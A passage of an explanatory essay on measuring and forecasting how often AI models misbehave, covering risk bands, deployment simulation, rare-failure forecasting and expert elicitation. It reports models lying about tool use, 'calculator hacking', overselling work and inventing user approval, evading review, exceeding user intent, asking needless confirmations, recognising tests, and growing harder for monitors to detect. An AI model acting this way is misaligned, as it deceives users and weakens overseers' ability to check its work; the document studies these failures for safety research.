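More testing would narrow the estimate, but it might not be worth the money. Measuring a rate of 0.4% to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 96,000 tasks. At $10 each, they would cost nearly $1 million, yet the company would add the same confirmation prompt whether the rate was 0.36% or 0.44%. It would do better to spend some of that money checking whether customers' projects are like the test projects, because the answer could change its decision.

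A band that is good enough for one decision can be too coarse for another. If customers run five million tasks in the three months, "medium" means between 5,000 and 50,000 tasks with wrongly deleted files. That range is enough to justify the prompt, but the head of customer support can't plan staffing around it.

### Fixed limits, quartiles and unaided judgement

The company could also have assigned the band by rank, without fixing any limits. It tracks 20 behaviours, so if file deletion is the fourth most frequent, it falls in the top quarter, which the company could label "high". Ranking takes less evidence because the assessors only have to order the behaviours by frequency.

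Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, used quartiles in this way for the actions of people rather than of an AI system. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with different kinds of information from an AI tool, and catalogued 60 actions. For each kind of information, they ranked the actions by number of mentions and labelled the top quartile high frequency, the second medium and the bottom low. Their definition leaves out the third quartile. Designers can use the catalogue to see which actions came up most. Limits such as "10% of users" would have implied more precision than the interviews could support, because there were only 14 people, who talked for different lengths of time about an imagined situation.

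Quartiles suit the coding company if it has time to fix five faults and wants to know which are most common. They are a poor basis for deciding whether to release, because a quarter of the behaviours will always be rated "high", however rare they become.

The assessors could also show the evidence to a few colleagues and ask them to choose low, medium or high without any limits or ranking. One might choose "low" because 99.6% of the test tasks went fine. Another might choose "high" because losing a file can destroy a week's work, which is a judgement about severity. This is the quickest method, and it can draw on experience that is hard to put into numbers, but people can mean different things by the same word, as with Kent's "serious possibility".

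| Method | What the assessors need | Band for file deletion | Band if all 20 rates fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | A rough estimate of the rate | Medium | Low |
| Quartiles | The order of the 20 behaviours | High | High |
| Unaided judgement | Any evidence | Varies with the person | Varies with the person |

Only fixed limits would show the company that its assistant had improved.

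### Bands in a risk assessment framework

It is hard to find published cases of researchers sorting an AI system's behaviours into low, medium and high frequency because they couldn't get base rates. AI assessors more often use such bands for the chance of a harm, which depends on the rate of a behaviour and several other factors.

In the framework from Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor describes a scenario that leads from an AI system's capability to a harm in the world, and divides it into steps. In a simple case, the chance of the harm is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that the misuse leads to harm. The assessor bases each estimate on whatever evidence is available. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that is partial evidence for one step, and the assessor has to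 judge how closely the test resembled real use.

The assessor then gives the scenario a likelihood level and a severity level. Eight of the nine likelihood levels each span a factor of ten, from chances of 1 in 10 or more down to 1 in 100 million. The six severity levels range from one death or $10 million in damage to 500 million deaths or $400 trillion. A risk matrix combines the two levels into a rating from 0 to 9. For example, a scenario with a 1–10% chance of killing at least 700 but fewer than 40,000 people gets a 6.

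These bands are much better defined than a bare "low", but their unit of exposure is inconsistent. Wisakanto and colleagues define likelihood as the chance that the outcome occurs within a set period, such as one year or five, but the explanation accompanying their scale describes it as a chance per attempt. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing some harm in any one task and carries out 2 million tasks a year. The per-attempt chance falls in the second-lowest of the decade bands, but the chance that the harm happens at least once in the year is about 63%, which falls in the top one. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities there will be, so a careful assessor would convert the figure, but a hurried one might just use the per-task figure.

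Some of the familiar events are also in the wrong bands. The scale places a straight flush in poker between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and four of a kind between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The real odds on the initial deal are about 1 in 72,000 for a straight flush and 1 in 4,165 for four of a kind, so the two should swap bands. Rolling a double six three times in a row is in the band for 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but its chance is 1 in 46,656. The levels also jump from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a trillion, which leaves no place for the one-in-a-billion failures that aircraft certifiers worry about. The workbook is an early version and these problems are easy to correct, but they weaken the claim that bands help people without statistical training, because those people are the most likely to rely on the examples.

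Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people are bad at telling one very low probability from another, and that the examples provided may anchor their thinking. They add that for events that have never happened, nobody can check the estimates against data, and another team may not reproduce them. They also warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results. They still think a documented order of magnitude is a better basis for decisions than a statement that some harm is "plausible". That seems right if the reasoning is available for others to criticise.

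They also criticize AI companies' safety policies for using coarse risk categories, which they argue oversimplify complicated risks and make it hard to distinguish degrees of concern. This doesn't quite contradict their own use of bands, because their levels have numerical limits and a written scenario behind each rating, while the companies' policies, they say, lack measurable thresholds.

### The EU Code and Anthropic's risk reports

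The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, but can choose whether to do so in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. Validaitor, a vendor, mentions risk matrices and probability distributions as possible formats. One company could therefore publish a probability distribution and another the word "low", and a regulator would have trouble comparing them.

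Anthropic summarises its ratings of catastrophic risk from its Claude models in words. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the equivalent risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and neither summary gives a number.

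Others can still challenge a bare label if the company publishes its reasoning. In the same month, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was also "very low". The independent evaluator METR examined the argument and some non-public material, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its rating. METR could criticise the evidence and the steps of the argument, but without a stated limit for "very low", people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about whether the term applies.

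Writers can also easily print the wrong word. The executive summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which describes the models and their safety tests, originally gave their alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company deliberately raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported the change in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

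In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that the new rating reflects its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A rating can reasonably rise for this reason. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,100. If the assessor becomes only 90% sure of the lower figure, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 without any new measurement. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the company has found more bad behaviour or has become less sure of its earlier estimate, and these call for different responses.

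The word also doesn't show how confident the company is in its rating. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development "low". According to a news report on Webull, it was less confident in this rating than in previous reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in the models' abilities. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low" with noticeably less conviction, although the February report that METR reviewed had argued for "very low". A separate confidence rating like the IPCC's would have shown this loss of confidence at a glance, but Anthropic had to explain it in prose.

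The August review also led Anthropic to raise a risk rating for an earlier period. rud.is reports that the company did this for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. This is a good argument for review dates, because a band can be wrong for months when a safeguard it relied on isn't working, and nobody will find out unless someone is assigned to recheck it.

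### Standard terms for AI safety

If every laboratory chooses its own words, readers have to learn a new scale for each report. Some people in AI safety have proposed that the whole field use the IPCC's likelihood terms instead, particularly in writing for the public. Climate scientists, whose claims often confused the public, have used defined terms like these since the 1990s. Readers who know the terms from climate reports wouldn't have to learn new ones. Writers could also put the range in brackets after the word, as in "unlikely (0–33%)", so nobody would need to look it up.

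The main objection is that the IPCC's terms are too coarse for very small probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues use nine likelihood levels, seven of which fall entirely within the IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%). Deletion rates of 0.04% and 0.4% also fall within it, although the coding company would release the assistant unchanged at 0.04% and add a confirmation prompt at 0.4%. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" might well both become "exceptionally unlikely", which would have hidden the change in August.

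The proposal's supporters recognise this problem, and one answer is to give numbers for extreme probabilities and keep the words for the rest. That would help, but many of the probabilities that matter most in AI safety are extreme, so writers would often need the numbers. The field could also add terms for probabilities below 1%, but it would then no longer share a scale with climate science, and having a shared scale was one of the reasons for borrowing it.

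Standard terms would still need a unit of exposure, such as a single task. If the coding assistant deletes the wrong file in 0.4% of tasks, then in the IPCC's terms it is "exceptionally unlikely" to do so in any one task and "virtually certain" to do so at least once in five million tasks. Both statements are correct, so a company that wanted to sound reassuring could publish only the first.

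## The case for measuring and forecasting rates

Some researchers think assessors give up on measurement too early. A developer that has already released one model has records of millions of conversations with it, and people will probably ask the next model for much the same things. By running the next model on those conversations, the developer can estimate before release how often it will misbehave. After release, the developer can count how often the model actually misbehaves to see how far off the estimate was.

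### Replaying old conversations

This method is deployment simulation, which means replaying real past conversations with a new model's answers to estimate its behaviour rates before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
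2. Have the new model write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. For each behaviour on the list, fix the grader's instructions and count the answers it flags. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, run the same grader on a sample of its real conversations and compare the rates.

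Suppose a user asked the current model for the time of a train and then wrote "are you sure?" The new model receives the conversation up to and including that question, then answers it. If it claims to have rechecked the timetable but never opened it, the grader should flag a lie about tool use.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. They measured rates per answer and used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. The sample left out business customers, people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and conversations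 with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use this second set. Nobody could have fitted those forecasts to the outcomes, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model.

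### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each of three releases, with the outcomes. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. The true rates ranged from about one to more than 300 per 100,000, so even with errors of that size a developer can tell fairly well which problems are common.

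A developer may care most about whether a behaviour will become more or less frequent. To predict this, Williams and colleagues compared simulations of the old and new models. They also looked at what OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse difficult prompts that provoked bad answers in the past, would have predicted. The tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

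Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties. No model gave a bad answer to the extremism prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which the scoring counted as wrong. A coin toss would have got about half of those right, but a test that can't detect a change is still not much use. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, simulation got 8 right and the difficult prompts got 9.

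Forecasting that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did takes much less compute than simulation, and simulation didn't beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The score penalises a forecast more the lower the probability it gave to the observed counts.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better when rates moved. It was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. However, a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be, and can only see where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and the old rate was the better guess for four of them.

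| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Closer guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
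| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | Old rate |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | Old rate |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Old rate |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Old rate |

Eight cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that OpenAI should not have simply replaced its old rates with the new forecasts. Advance warning of the threefold rise in lies about tools would have been very useful, but the apparent halving of made-up facts would have been falsely reassuring.

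A developer could also combine the two sources by multiplying the old model's measured rate by the simulated change between the models. An error that affects both models' simulations equally will cancel out. For harassment, this gives about 54 per 100,000, which is much nearer to the true rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, it does worse than the direct forecast, giving 81 rather than 92 when the true rate was 110.

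The forecasts the team registered before release did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The April set clearly beat the difficult prompts at first, but the team then found a mistake in how it had converted those tests into rates. Fixing the mistake improved the tests' estimates, and simulation's lead shrank to 6 of 9 behaviours (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation because the team made the fix after seeing the outcomes.

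### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI's simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 11, so the simulation also predicted a decrease when the rate increased.

Simulation was better at discovering this behaviour than at predicting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated answers would have revealed it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

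To find out why forecasts failed, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the users' messages come from the same deployment, any difference between the simulated and real answers is due to the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that the main cause was generating the answers with different software from the live product's, and it has since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix removes errors as large as the one for calculator hacking.

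The remaining errors came from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates within deployments and found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. For the behaviours that changed most, switching models mattered more. OpenAI also adjusted its models' standing instructions during these deployments, so users' habits may not explain all of the drift. OpenAI checked its forecasts over two weeks in March, and a forecast that was right then could be wrong by May. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to even out seasonal changes, but now thinks using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

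Drift would be a bigger problem if a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, such as make payments. No old conversation would contain a request to pay a bill, so the simulation would miss whatever goes wrong when people start making such requests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

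None of these comparisons tests the grader, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. If it misses half of the lies about tools in both samples, the forecast can match the outcome while the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the small errors in this study show only that OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag. Finding the true rate would require human labels and a correction for the grader's mistakes.

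For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which can show that the model knew a fact was false. Williams and colleagues warn that this will stop working if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

### Whether the model knows it is in a test

Another problem with ordinary safety tests is evaluation awareness, meaning the model can tell it is being tested. Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that they are tests because real people wrote the messages.

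Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it does what its developers intend) and for any thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
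|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The gap between simulation and the traditional tests is so large that it would remain even with considerable measurement error. The separate copy seemed to recognise tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or people informally trying out the model.

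However, GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations from its own deployment. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and it might notice that they don't sound like its own. The figures above don't measure whether this happens.

### Simulating agents that use tools

Rates are easier to measure and forecast for chat than for agents. An agent that edits files and sends network requests may use hundreds of tools in one session, and the results depend on files and services that have changed since that session. The developer can't test an unreleased model on live systems, because it might cause the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent.

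OpenAI uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then tried to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

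When the team simulated GPT-5.4 this way, misbehaviour rates were close to those in the real sessions. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

OpenAI has kept using the method. In its GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI said the model went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low absolute rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* attributes many of the observations of the model's misbehaviour to deployment simulation. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

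That looks like a large improvement, but OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased, meaning its misbehaviour is harder for an observer to detect. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the grader missing more misbehaviour. Without separate recall figures for the two models, readers can't tell how much.

### Behaviours too rare for the sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Pinterest does with posts.

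In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't appeared in testing. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query will usually record a pass for this request, just as it would for a harmless one, even though their elicitation probabilities differ.

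Suppose the tester has 1,000 queries. The method takes the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities and converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. Among 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 scores as high as the top query, and about one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest scores from many kinds of distribution fall roughly on a straight line when set against the logarithm of their rarity:

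ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n reaches, and the tester finds a and b by fitting the line to the ten points. Extending the line to n = 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst query among 100,000.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in n, here by a third. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures, but a set of 100,000 queries should include one that produces a failure about once in 60 attempts.

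Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so the method tends to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating.

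Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact wording, because the researchers could compute this without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers and looked for any that contained a key piece of information. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

A behaviour rate is the average elicitation probability over everything people ask. A single terrible query may barely affect it, so a forecast for the worst query doesn't estimate the rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in n queries, which is closer to what a developer needs for a harm that must never happen. Either forecast applies only if later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when they differ, and they note that attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. Their forecasts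 also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while a large service handles billions a day.

These experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which newer models have long since superseded. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied rare behaviours in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models, but they didn't retest the straight-line method. Their method breaks one small probability into several larger ones. For example, the tester runs some random prompts and keeps the 10% that produce the longest answers. The tester then makes small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose answers are all at least as long as the shortest one kept, and again keeps the top 10%. If 30% of the answers in a third set, made the same way, exceed the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

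Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. But the behaviours they measured were excessive length and repetition, and they tested the two commercial models only for length. They generated the prompts from random points in the space that another model uses to represent words, so the prompts do not resemble a sample of real messages. They therefore say that their results are not estimates of how often the behaviours occur in deployment.

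*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a third method, which alters a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. The tester samples from this version and weights each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's probability of giving one is about one in a million. The method estimates the risk for one query at a time and requires access to the model's internals.

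All three methods cut the number of answers a tester needs, but none supplies the realistic mix of queries that is deployment simulation's main strength. A developer could apply the three methods to replayed conversations, and Williams and colleagues cite two of these studies among the ways to extend their method to rarer failures.

### What outsiders can measure

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private conversations. The nearest public substitute is WildChat, a set of a million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish them. Williams and colleagues ran three GPT-5-series models on 100,000 of these. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would do better on a given behaviour were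 right 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. That is too loose for comparing two similar models, but good enough to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000. GPT-5.1 also committed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real traffic, although the WildChat conversations date from well before any model was known to do this.

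Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated their forecasts with the reasoning hidden from the grader. For the dishonest behaviours, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of how often a model conceals its uncertainty got much worse, which makes sense because a grader often needs to see the doubt in the model's reasoning to know that the answer left it out.

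For the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll also put the forecast errors at about 37 times those for the other behaviours. A few extreme misses probably account for most of this gap, given the average of 3.6 across the dishonest behaviours. WildChat has few relevant conversations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

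An auditor can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge which answers were misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that models with more everyday faults may also tend towards serious ones, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, but they don't know which is right. The second explanation would make the overall score less useful for judging the risk of rare, severe behaviour.

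Outsiders can also use public records to count what agents did, instead of running a simulation. *SWE-chat* is a dataset of about 6,000 real coding sessions from open-source developers. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce graded sessions from this dataset and some of its own. One behaviour it looked for was overselling, in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than it was. The false test reports in the coding assistant example would count as overselling.

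Transluce's grader found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, but only 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case, such as inventing a user's approval. Using the same definition, the grader found overselling in 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions, about a sixth of the SWE-chat rate. One difference between the two groups of users may be the work they gave the agents. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a Redwood Research essay about similar behaviour, says that long, hard tasks probably make such faults more common and more visible than they are in typical use.

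A few people or models can also dominate a public dataset. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases in which an agent evaded review of its work, almost half the total. That user may have had so many because they set unusually explicit review rules, which the agent then broke. More than three-quarters of the sessions graded for overselling came from a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the 34.7% rate largely reflects that model. Its successor, Opus 4.7, had a rate of 17.4%, but in only 46 sessions. Transluce also warns against comparing models because people used them for different tasks.

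The 34.7% also looks alarming beside OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 0.26% of its answers. Part of the gap arises because the first rate is per session and the second is per answer. A SWE-chat session has about ten user prompts, and if each had an independent 0.26% chance of a false claim, about 2.7% of sessions would contain one. The remaining factor of 13 must come from differences in the models, the tasks and the definitions. Transluce has published its data, so anyone who thinks its definition is too broad can relabel the transcripts and calculate another rate, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with the conversations behind the 0.26%.

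## The case for numerical estimates from expert judgement

An analyst who calls a behaviour's frequency "low" usually has some range in mind, and would be surprised to learn that the behaviour happens in half of all conversations. Supporters of numerical estimates want the analyst to write the range down, even if it rests only on judgement. Readers can then combine it with other figures, compare it with what happens later, and point to the part they think is wrong.

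*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives the example of a risk model that predicts AI will increase the damage from some kind of cyberattack tenfold. If yearly losses then stay flat, the model's makers know they should review it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

An expert's numerical estimate is a subjective probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a probability expresses what an assessor thinks, given the knowledge available. An assessor who is unsure can give a range, such as 25% to 50%, instead of a single figure, such as 40%.

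### Building an estimate from steps

Few people have a useful intuition about the yearly chance that an AI system causes a particular disaster. Murray and colleagues therefore divide the disaster into a sequence of steps. They estimate how often something starts the sequence, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm would result. Where they can, they take starting values from historical data on a world without AI, then ask experts how much AI would change them.

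Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. One version, the IDEA protocol, aims to reduce overconfidence. For each step, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the true value lies between the two limits. They answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again, without having to agree.

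A computer then fits a probability distribution to each answer and links the steps in a network. It draws one value for each step, combines them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval for the whole scenario. If every step has to succeed, the computer multiplies the probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For routes that work 30% and 20% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

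Suppose the coding company wants to know how likely its assistant is to destroy a customer's live database in the next year. Its experts give these estimates:

| Step | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to delete the database | 10% | 5–20% |
| The user approves the deletion | 20% | 10–40% |
| The backup fails | 5% | 2.5–10% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.1%, or one customer in 1,000. Multiplying the low values gives 0.0125%, and multiplying the high values gives 0.8%. But if the experts' errors on the three steps are unrelated, all three estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. Each step's limits are a factor of two from its best guess. If the uncertainty is also roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power √3, or about 3.3, so the 90% interval for the result is about 0.03% to 0.33%. Its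 upper limit is 11 times its lower limit, compared with four times for each step.

However, the errors may well be related. An expert who thinks too highly of the company's customers will underestimate both careless approvals and bad backups. If the errors always moved together, the interval would be the full 0.0125% to 0.8%. Murray and colleagues preserve some of this relationship by taking all the values in each simulation run from the same expert.

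The events can also depend on each other. Suppose a fifth of customers are careless. They approve 60% of deletions, and their backups fail 21% of the time. The others approve 10%, and their backups fail 1% of the time. The averages are still 20% and 5%, but the chance of both an approval and a failed backup is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 2.6%, rather than the 1% given by multiplying the averages. If careless and careful customers are equally likely to face an attempted deletion, the yearly chance of losing the database rises from 0.1% to 0.26%.

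The experts could have avoided this mistake by estimating how often the backup fails when the user has approved the deletion, which is 13% of the time. Murray and colleagues ask for conditional estimates like this one. Their estimates still leave out some dependencies. For example, more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed.

### When the tests find nothing

A test record can be combined with a judgement made before the test. This prior judgement takes the form of a probability distribution over the possible rates. Suppose an assessor starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and then sees no cases in n independent trials. The chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the assessor weights each rate by this amount and takes the average:

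expected rate = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 3,600 clean trials, the expected rate is 1 in 3,602. The rule of three gives a higher figure for the same record, 1 in 1,200, because it is an upper limit on the rate rather than its expected value.

The uniform prior implies an expected rate of 50% before any testing, which hardly anyone would believe of a rare fault. The beta distribution, which Murray and colleagues fit to their experts' probabilities, allows other starting points. Its two parameters, *a* and *b*, act roughly like the numbers of trials with and without the fault that the assessor has already seen. The uniform prior sets both to 1. After *n* clean trials, the expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

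| Prior (a, b) | Expected rate before testing | After 3,600 clean trials | After 1 million clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3,602 | 1 in 1,000,002 |
| More weight near 0 and 1 (0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 7,202 | 1 in 2,000,002 |
| Rare (1, 999) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 1,001,000 |
| Very rare (1, 999,999) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,003,600 | 1 in 2 million |

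The answers differ by a factor of almost 300 after 3,600 trials, but by a factor of two after a million. The prior therefore matters most for behaviours too rare to test properly. A developer that starts from "very rare" and runs 3,600 clean trials is reporting little more than its original opinion, but if it publishes the prior, a sceptical reader can substitute another.

### Nine experts on cyberattacks

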